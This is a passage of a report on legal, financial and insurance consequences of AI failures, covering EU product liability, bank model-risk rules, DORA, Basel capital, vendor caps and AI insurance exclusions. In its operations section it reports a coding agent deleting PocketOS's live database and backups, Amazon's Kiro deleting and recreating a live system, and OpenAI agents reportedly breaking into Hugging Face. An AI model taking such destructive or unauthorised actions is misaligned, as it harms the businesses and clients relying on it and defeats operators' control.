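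The same presumption applies if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. For example, if the law required the company to block doses above a safe limit and it left out the block, she would not have to explain why the model recommended the wrong dose. A court would also presume a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

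Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind, as too much insulin causes low blood sugar. Even if she cannot rely on any of these presumptions, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and she shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely. The company may rebut any presumption, for example by showing that she entered someone else's weight.

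A regulator may fine a company for missing a safety requirement, and injured users may then rely on the same breach to establish that the product was defective. A company negotiating with a regulator should therefore consider how much any admission would help later claimants, since the damages might easily exceed the fine.

The breached duty must be one meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A missing postal address on the packaging would not help the insulin user's claim, even if the law required one. For AI systems, courts will have to decide which duties in the AI Act count as product safety requirements and what harm each is meant to prevent. A duty to test for accuracy seems likely to support an injury claim, but a duty to register a system is unlikely to.

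Breaking legal requirements hurts a manufacturer's legal position much more than following them helps it. A manufacturer has a defence if following a legal requirement caused the defect, but following every requirement is not a defence in itself. If the insulin app was unsafe, the company could be liable even if the app had passed every mandatory test.

### Which losses fall outside the directive

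The directive allows only individuals to claim compensation, and only for some kinds of damage. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for professional purposes. For example, a family can claim if a faulty AI system wipes their photographs, but an architect who loses a client's drawings in the same way cannot.

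Financial losses, such as wages lost during a hospital stay, count only if they follow from one of the listed kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as purchases for their users. A company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Moffatt's overpaid fare, Mobley's lost job opportunities and the retired teacher's refused loan would all fall outside the directive.

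These people can still bring claims under data protection law, contract or negligence, which the directive leaves intact. But its rules on disclosure and presumptions don't apply to those claims. Claims over many of the most common AI failures in offices, banks and call centres therefore still follow the ordinary rules of proof.

### Whether member states are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and at least one, Austria, will probably be late. Its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new law would remove the €500 of property damage that Austrian claimants now bear themselves, which would make small claims more worthwhile.

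When states miss such a deadline, the European Commission can start a procedure against them by sending a letter of formal notice. It did this over several other directives in September 2026 and gave governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). This does little for someone injured in the meantime, because a directive binds states and she generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. A company selling across the EU could face the new rules in one country and the old ones in another for some months, so it would be sensible to prepare for the new ones everywhere.

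### How fast lawsuits are growing

US lawsuits related to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the Gallagher Re report that Risk & Insurance summarises. The report counts just over 700 suits from 2020 to 2025, with filings rising 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. Together these figures imply only 30 to 35 suits in 2021 and roughly 350 in 2025.

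Testudo, which helped produce the report, sells insurance against AI lawsuits, so it benefits if companies worry about them. The count may still be accurate, and an increase is unsurprising because many more people use these tools than in 2021. The acceleration in 2025 is better evidence of growing exposure than the 978% increase because it starts from a larger number.

The count is a limited guide to AI failures. Patent claims make up 11.9% of the suits and copyright claims 11.2%, and many of these probably concern how companies built their models rather than a model that went wrong. The figures also don't show how many claimants won or how much they received. Because the count covers generative AI suits, it may miss cases about scoring and screening models. An organisation estimating its own chance of a claim would do better to start with the complaints it receives and the number of people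 its systems affect.

### Whether existing law is enough

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, because it thought existing law left a gap. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

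The European Parliament was still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called it "a big mistake", and the Greens also want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That only partly answers the critics, because the Act mostly sets duties and penalties, and a fine paid to the state doesn't compensate the person who was hurt.

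The court cases better support relying on existing law, because both decisions applied old rules to new technology without much difficulty. The Canadian tribunal needed no new rule to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. In Mobley's case, Workday argued that any change should come from legislators, and the court answered that Congress had already dealt with the problem by including agents in the definition of an employer.

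Critics reply that a right to compensation is little use to claimants who can't prove fault. To show that a company was careless, they have to know what it did and what it should have done differently, and the company holds most of that evidence. Responsibility may also be split between a model developer, a software vendor and a deployer, each of whom can blame the others. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed this problem and the gaps left by the withdrawn directive with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

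Opacity is a much bigger problem for Mobley than it was for Moffatt, who had a screenshot of the wrong answer and a web page that contradicted it. More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties still disagree about whether Workday's AI scored most of the applicants. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. Without records of applicants' ages and whether the AI scored them, an applicant could be unable to prove her case even if she understood neural networks perfectly.

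European equality law reduces the problem somewhat. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. But a rejected applicant may not have those initial facts. EU-wide rules also ban age discrimination at work but not in lending, so the pensioners in the hypothetical lender example would have to rely on national law.

Existing law therefore seems adequate when the victim can see the failure, but much less adequate when only a company's records show it. The withdrawn directive would have helped in the second case, but probably would not have solved the problem, because claimants would still have had to show fault.

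The Product Liability Directive may also not cover harm caused during testing, before a system goes on sale, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive in any case, because only natural persons can. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development.

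## How AI disrupts operations, and the rules on models and resilience

A person who sues over an AI failure often needs the company's records to prove what went wrong. The company needs much of the same information sooner, because without it the failure may go unnoticed.

### How AI systems fail at work

These are the main operational failures, with examples from a bank:

| Failure | Example | What usually reveals it |
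|---|---|---|
| Drift, a loss of accuracy as the data or the world changes | A model trained on salaried borrowers scores more and more freelancers | Comparing new inputs with the training data, and predictions with outcomes |
| Wrong but plausible output | A drafting tool puts the wrong repayment date in a letter | Staff who read a random sample, or test questions with known answers |
| Security compromise | An attacker tampers with the data that a fraud model learns from | Access logs and unusual transfers of data |
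| Damaging action by an agent | An agent deletes customer files or pays the wrong supplier | A sudden loss of service, or accounts that don't balance |
| Loss of an outside model supplier | The supplier has an outage or withdraws the version the bank uses | Failed requests |

Drift is the hardest of these to notice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a credit model that gradually starts scoring a new kind of customer. It processes every application on time, so the usual monitoring shows a healthy service while its decisions get steadily worse. To catch this, engineers have to monitor the model's inputs and how well its predictions match outcomes.

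Checking a model's predictions against outcomes is slow. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default, but the bank may wait a year or more to find out. It also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Checks on the model's inputs give an earlier warning, but they can miss a fault that affects a small group.

A common check in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which adds up the changes across bands of applicants:

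PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Analysts often treat an index below 0.1 as stable. Suppose 1% of the invented lender's applicants normally had no recorded income, and the unread pension field raised that to 4%. With two bands, zero income and some income, the index would be about 0.04, so an analyst would see no reason to investigate. A simple alert on the number of zero incomes, which had quadrupled, would probably have exposed the fault in the first month.

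Finding plausible errors in text takes a lot of reading. If 1% of the letters a tool writes contain an error, a supervisor who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and she would have to read about 300 to reach 95%. Generative systems can give different answers to the same question, so the bank needs to keep the original letters if it wants to investigate later.

Security failures may become more frequent because attackers use AI too. Shelby reports that the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned in May 2026 that the most advanced models already exceed a skilled human's cyber capabilities, and work faster and at lower cost. The three authorities told firms to get better at fixing vulnerabilities, overseeing suppliers and recovering from attacks.

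### An agent that deleted a company's database

PocketOS is a US startup that makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*).

The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also widened its use of delayed deletion. Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog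 that this gives customers 48 hours to change their minds.

There seems to be no public figure for the cost. It would include business lost by both PocketOS and its clients, and whether the clients could recover any of their losses would depend largely on their contracts. For a car rental firm that had never used an AI agent, the incident was a supplier outage.

Companies sometimes dispute that AI caused an incident. In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed a decision by Amazon's coding tool Kiro to delete and recreate a system. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. In a statement, it called the event "extremely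 limited" and said it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

Both explanations can be true, because an agent needs permission to do damage, and a person with the same permission might not do the same. But if a company files every such event under access control, its loss data will make agents look safer than they are.

### Dependence on one supplier

PocketOS got its data back because its supplier, Railway, could recover it. Less than four weeks later, on 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024, reissued after the Railway incident). The article originally covered a $124 billion Australian fund that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with another company.

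These were failures of cloud suppliers, but a bank that rents an AI model over the internet faces much the same risk. The supplier can also change the model without any outage, which changes the bank's results. This problem is less common with storage. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every day would help the bank notice such changes.

A firm's separate uses of one supplier can also add up to a serious dependence. Shelby gives the example of a financial firm that uses one company's model for customer service, several internal tools and new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, but an outage would stop them all at once. Many other firms may use the same supplier, so the same outage could hit a whole sector, which also worries their insurers.

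The usual remedy for a model outage is to build software that can switch to another model. This helps, but the replacement gives different answers. If a bank has never tested it on the bank's own cases, the switch may avoid an outage but produce a series of plausible errors.

### The US guidance on model risk

Finance has the most developed rules on model failures because banks relied on statistical models for lending and trading long before chatbots existed. From 2011, the main US document was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

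The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method of calculation that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The definition covers credit scores but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without drawing on such theory, such as a program that rejects applicants under 18.

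The new definition of model risk covers only adverse financial consequences, whereas SR 11-7 covered adverse consequences in general. Wrongly refusing someone a loan therefore counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money. The Basel definition of operational risk has the same limit.

How much work a model deserves depends mainly on its materiality, which combines two things:

- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
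- **Purpose** is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally rank higher.

A simple model that prices $10 billion of mortgages therefore needs more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that predicts queues in branches. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor it and watch for signs that it is becoming more important. The agencies also want banks to consider models together, since several may share data. The lender's unread pension field, for instance, could distort its fraud checks and credit limits as well as its scores.

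Effective challenge means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to be heard. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw does not provide effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore her.

Validation tests whether the model performs as expected, normally before anyone uses it. Validators examine the design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare the outputs with real outcomes. A bank with an urgent business need can use the model before validation is complete, but it should tell the people involved about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change. If performance worsens, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

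The same principles apply to models from vendors, which often keep their code and data secret. The bank should still understand the model's design and development data, check its results against actual outcomes, and document any changes the bank makes to suit its business.

### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank could therefore skip effective challenge without breaking any rule, but supervisors could still act against the bank if an unchallenged model caused a large loss.

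The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other AI models. There is a technical case for this. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) had already argued that one-time validation and periodic reviews suit stable models but work badly for systems whose behaviour keeps changing. But if those methods don't work, the exclusion leaves banks to develop new ones themselves, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out.

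Hsu (a former acting head of the OCC), Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the exclusion has made it harder for regulators and banks to discuss agents in the same terms. Their draft proposes a standard profile for each agent that records how independently it works, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. For example, a loan agent's profile might record that it can collect credit records and fill in applications but needs a person's approval before each change to the bank's systems. A new model version or wider access could void the profile until the bank retested the agent. This would deal with unannounced changes by suppliers better than an annual review, provided the bank learns of them.

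The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published it.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners. It mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The OCC asks examiners to judge a system by the consequences of failure rather than by its sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing, suppliers, human oversight and recovery, but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

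Banks will probably prepare for these questions anyway. By mid-2026, federal examiners were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a list of questions and documents from their umbrella group.

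It is less clear what examiners can do about unsatisfactory answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator argued that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

### Binding rules in the EU and the UK's approach

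The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information technology in general, and Shelby points out that this includes any AI system that supports a financial service. DORA is binding, and national authorities can penalise firms that break it. It has four main parts:

- **Risk management.** The firm must identify its systems, protect them, detect problems and plan its recovery. Its management body is ultimately responsible.
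- **Incident reporting.** The firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within about a month after that.
- **Testing.** The firm must test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year. Authorities also require some firms to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years.
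- **Suppliers.** The firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, include certain terms in them, and have an exit plan for suppliers that support critical functions.

EU authorities also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

DORA and SR 26-2 cover different subjects, so contrasting them as binding and non-binding is a little unfair to the US. American banks also have some binding duties about technology, such as telling regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). But no US rule requires a bank to validate a generative model in a particular way.

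In the UK, the FCA has said it does not intend to write special AI rules, because the technology changes within months, and it applies its existing rules instead. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, covers models in its 2023 statement SS1/23. The statement's definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a bank would struggle to argue that a generative system is out of scope just because it produces text.

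UK resilience rules require a firm to identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, and show that it can stay within that tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. A bank might decide, for example, that customers can wait at most two days for a loan decision. It must then map everything the service depends on, including AI models, and test what happens if one fails. The Treasury can also bring suppliers under direct oversight if their failure would threaten the financial system.

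| | US: SR 26-2 | EU: DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models | Information technology | Models and the continuity of services |
| Legal force | Guidance that supervisors don't enforce | Binding law | Supervisory expectations for models, binding rules for resilience |
| Generative AI | Outside its scope | Within scope as technology | Within scope |
| Suppliers | Advice on validating their models | Contract terms, exit plans and direct oversight of critical suppliers | Firms map them, and authorities can oversee those that the Treasury designates |

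### Whether AI rules and resilience rules miss each other

Shelby argues that a firm can comply with rules on trustworthy AI and still be unprepared for an outage. Rules such as the EU AI Act cover whether a system is safe, fair, accurate and well documented, while resilience rules cover whether a service continues when something fails. Different teams usually handle the two and rarely share a register, so a firm may test a model for bias but never ask how it would operate without the model.

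Shelby's solution is to classify each AI system by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. Suppose a firm replaces its rule-based software for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and scraps the old software. Even an excellent model can fail, and the firm would then have nothing to fall back on. A customer-service chatbot is less dangerous if the firm keeps a call centre with enough trained staff to take over, but managers may cut the call centre when they see how well the chatbot works.

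A written fallback can be misleading. The invented lender has a manual process on paper, but its staff can process only a quarter of applications by hand, so the plan works only for a short outage. Shelby proposes that firms rehearse their fallbacks, which should expose such a shortfall before a real failure does.

The argument is weaker on whether the rules leave a gap. Shelby says resilience rules can miss a system that is running but producing wrong results, because firms measure disruption by how long a service is down. But the UK definition of an impact tolerance requires a length of time "in addition to any other relevant metrics", so a bank can already set a limit on wrong decisions. DORA covers the integrity of data as well as its availability, but its definition of an incident centres on the security of systems, and it isn't clear that ordinary model drift would count as one. The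 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust.

The gap therefore seems to lie more in how firms apply the rules than in the rules themselves. This is plausible, given how often departments keep separate risk registers, but the evidence is thin. The paper's cases are invented, and it includes no survey of how many firms keep their AI systems out of their resilience plans.

Shelby also concedes that a firm can monitor drift fairly well in a model it hosts, but much less well in one it rents, because it can't see inside the model and the supplier may change the version without notice. UK authorities are working on how to divide responsibility between suppliers and firms. Until they settle that, a firm that rents a critical model should assume it has to do the monitoring itself.

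### How losses can raise a bank's required capital

When an AI failure costs a bank money, it may also have to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Operational losses in the Basel rules include fines, settlements and damages, because the definition of operational risk includes legal risk. The Basel formula is:

Required capital = BIC × ILM

BIC, the business indicator component, depends on the bank's size. The bank calculates a business indicator from its income and expenses, then takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. ILM, the internal loss multiplier, reflects the bank's own history of losses:

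ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1. If LC is greater than BIC, the multiplier is above 1, and a bank with no losses has a multiplier of about 0.54.

A bank with a business indicator of €5 billion has a business indicator component of €120 million plus €600 million, or €720 million. If it loses an average of €48 million a year, its loss component is also €720 million, so it must hold €720 million in capital. If its credit model then discriminates and the bank pays a €200 million fine, its ten-year average loss rises to €68 million, its loss component rises to €1.02 billion, and the multiplier becomes about 1.11. The bank must now hold roughly €800 million, €80 million more than before, and paying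 the fine has left it with €200 million less to meet that requirement.

The Basel Committee lets regulators exclude loss history from the formula by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank. The EU and Australia have done so, and the UK will when its new capital rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The multiplier is also 1 by default for banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less. In all these cases, a fine doesn't change the capital the formula requires, so the bank in the example would still need €720 million if its regulator had excluded loss history. Supervisors could still demand extra capital from a bank with poor controls, and larger EU banks must still record their losses.

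With the multiplier switched off, the formula requires the same capital from two banks of the same size, even if only one tests its models carefully. That removes a financial reason to prevent losses. But past losses can be a poor guide to the risk of a current AI system, since a bank may have retired the faulty model long before it is fined. If the multiplier were in use and a fine came five years after the failure, the bank could still be holding extra capital for that model fifteen years after it went wrong.

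## Who pays: accounts, contracts and insurance

Unlike banks, most companies do not have to hold capital against operational losses. But after an AI failure, every company has to decide when to record the loss in its accounts and find out whether a supplier or an insurer will share it.

### When a loss reaches the accounts

A company has to record a likely legal loss, called a provision, before a court rules on it, and sometimes before anyone sues. IAS 37, the international standard that listed groups in the EU follow, requires a provision when a past event has created an obligation, the company will more likely than not have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. If payment is possible but unlikely, the company describes the claim in the notes to its accounts and deducts nothing from profit. If the chance of payment is remote, it can leave the claim out.

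US rules are similar but set a higher threshold for recording the loss. Payment must be "probable", which accountants often take to mean a chance of roughly 70% or more. A claim with a 60% chance of success would therefore reduce a German company's profit at once, but appear only in the notes to an American company's accounts.

The amount recorded can differ too. Suppose the hypothetical lender expects to pay between €2 million and €4 million to the pensioners it wrongly refused, and every amount in that range is equally likely. Under IAS 37 it would record the midpoint, €3 million. Under US rules it would record the low end, €2 million, and disclose the possible extra €2 million in the notes.

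The obligation comes from the wrongful refusals, so the lender may need a provision before the first claim arrives. US rules are more lenient and require disclosure of a claim nobody has raised only if somebody will probably raise it. Under either set of rules, the data team should tell the finance department about the unread pension field as soon as it tells the lawyers.

IAS 37 doesn't allow provisions for future operating losses, so the lender's lost lending shows up only as lower income in later months. The standard also allows a company to record an expected insurance payment only when it is virtually certain. If the insurer disputes the claim, the lender records the whole €3 million now and any insurance money perhaps years later. Its accounts can look quite weak in the meantime, even if it eventually recovers most of the loss.

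### Overstating what AI can do

Misleading investors about AI, which lawyers call AI washing, creates a separate liability even if the system harms nobody. In April 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping start-up Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. The authorities alleged that the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, and that overseas contractors did the work by hand.

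The alleged victims were the investors, who thought they were buying part of a technology company when the business was closer to a call centre. The shoppers may well have received what they ordered.

Zillow's shareholders alleged a subtler version of the same problem, that the company had given its pricing models too much credit. A company can reduce this risk by having its engineers check what it tells investors. If their records show that staff step in on 40% of calls, the annual report should not describe the service as fully automated.

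Warnings to investors help protect a company from lawsuits, but they have to be up to date. US courts have allowed suits against companies that warned something might happen when it already had. A lender that knows its model has wrongly refused 2,000 people can't safely write merely that its models "could" make errors.

### What vendor contracts leave with the deployer

A deployer that bought its AI system will usually try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the contract often prevents it from recovering much. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Other large model developers offer comparable terms.

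Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for an AI assistant, and its wrong advice leads to $2 million in claims from patients. Under such a cap, the clinic could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. The patients could still claim the full $2 million from the clinic.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims. If a publisher sues an advertising agency because AI-written copy reproduces its text, the vendor pays for the defence and any damages. These promises usually have conditions. For example, the agency must not have deliberately copied the text or switched off the vendor's filters.

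According to CSIS, these indemnities exclude, among other things, bodily injury, employment discrimination, defamation, AI-driven fraud and regulators' penalties. These are most of the claims a deployer would worry about. An employer facing a discrimination claim over a hiring tool would therefore have only the capped claim against its vendor.

This division makes some sense. The vendor chose the training data, so it can judge the copyright risk better than its customers can. The deployer decides whether to use the model to hire cashiers or write birthday cards, and that choice largely determines the risk of discrimination. CSIS also defends the vendors, arguing that they can't yet price their own exposure, let alone their customers'.

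This defence applies equally well to deployers, who know even less about the model. A hospital can control how its doctors use a diagnostic tool, but it can't inspect how the tool was trained or stop a faulty update. If the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees, the hospital pays for its own mistakes and for any losses above the cap that the developer's mistakes cause.

CSIS says even large customers routinely accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies sell the most advanced models. Smaller customers have less bargaining power and less money to absorb the loss. A deployer that can't change the cap can still reduce its exposure, for instance by having a nurse approve the replies the assistant drafts.

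### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The position of a large vendor is clearer in the case of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued it in 2024. In 2025, a judge found that training AI on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The liability came from how the company had collected its books, not from a malfunction in an AI system.

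Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. US copyright law normally allows damages of at least $750 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, that gives a range from about $360 million to $72 billion, which would have made it hard for an accountant to estimate the liability reliably before the settlement.

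The agreement spreads the payments over about two years:

| Amount | When Anthropic pays |
|---|---|
| $300 million | Shortly after preliminary approval in September 2025 |
| $300 million | Shortly after final approval in July 2026 |
| $450 million plus interest | Paid on 19 August 2026 |
| $450 million plus interest | By 25 September 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that is earlier |

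*Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the dates of the two larger payments, citing a report by the authors' lawyers to the court. The schedule fits what the authors have been receiving. The first three payments make up 70% of the total, and both the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, and the Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) put the first instalment for each book at about 70% of the award. The authors have to wait for the rest until Anthropic makes its final payment.

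A US company normally records the full loss from a settlement when it agrees to it, well before it has paid all the cash. Anthropic can keep using the last $450 million of its settlement until that payment is due, but it pays interest on the money.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the filing discloses that insurance did not cover the full copyright settlement. It also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers and often shareholder suits against the company.

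Anthropic could afford the shortfall. The entire settlement came to about 9% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, which was about $16.3 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A smaller developer with the same library of pirated books might have gone bankrupt, leaving the authors with much less.

Sellers reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. These are better for customers than indemnities limited to a year's fees, but they mean that one adverse ruling could require Anthropic to pay many customers. The settlement resolved claims about the company's past copying of books, not claims about what Claude writes. If a court found that Claude's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers might seek indemnity at once, and the value of the promise would depend on whether Anthropic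 could pay them all.

Beyond copyright, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes reports that, according to the filing, a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

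A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely such an event is. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later claims that they hid them, and they rarely attach probabilities. But the statement about insurance is believable, because insurance already falls short for much smaller losses. OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That would have paid for at most a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

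Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can make a company save for losses in an orderly way, and it can pass some of the risk on to other insurers. But the captive's own money still belongs to the group. If a catastrophe exhausted both the group's funds and its outside insurance, the victims would bear the remaining losses unless a government paid.

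### Silent AI cover and the new exclusions

Most deployers have only ordinary business insurance policies, which were written without AI in mind and don't mention it. These policies may still cover an AI-related loss because they don't exclude it. Insurers call this silent AI cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when ordinary property and liability policies turned out to cover data breaches that nobody had priced. Insurers responded by excluding cyber losses from those policies and selling separate cover.

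When a policy doesn't mention AI, it is hard to predict whether a claim will succeed. Suppose a fraudster imitates a finance director in an AI-generated video call, and an employee transfers €500,000. The company could describe this as a crime, a cyber incident or an employee's mistake, and each description points to a different policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to create it, the product that failed, or merely part of the background.

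Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by removing the cover. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording behind most US general liability policies, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, as well as "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation or copyright infringement in an advertisement. Some insurers have also drafted much broader "absolute" exclusions for other policies:

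| Exclusion | Type of policy | AI it applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Generative | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Generative | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate product liability cover | Generative | Injury and damage from products and completed work |
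| W.R. Berkley's absolute exclusion | Management and professional liability | Any AI | Any claim involving actual or alleged use of AI |

For example, a hardware store's chatbot might tell a customer to mix two cleaning products, which then give off a poisonous gas that injures her. CG 40 47 would remove cover for her injury, but CG 40 48 would not. If the chatbot instead accused a local builder of fraud, either exclusion would apply to the builder's defamation claim.

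These forms don't affect some of the most common AI failures in offices. General liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so an airline's insurer would have had no reason to pay for Moffatt's fare even without an exclusion. Discrimination claims over hiring usually fall under employment practices insurance. A deployer therefore has to check each of its policies separately.

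The wording will probably lead to disputes. According to Lyons, CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". An insurer could argue that a credit score is a response, even though a credit-scoring model doesn't write or draw anything. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. A system that only sorts good parts from bad may well fall outside the definition, so an exclusion meant for this sort of repeated loss might not apply.

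The phrase "arising out of" could cause further trouble, because US courts often read it as requiring only a fairly loose connection. If a copywriter uses AI to suggest a headline and writes the rest of an advertisement herself, an insurer might try to refuse a claim over any part of the advertisement.

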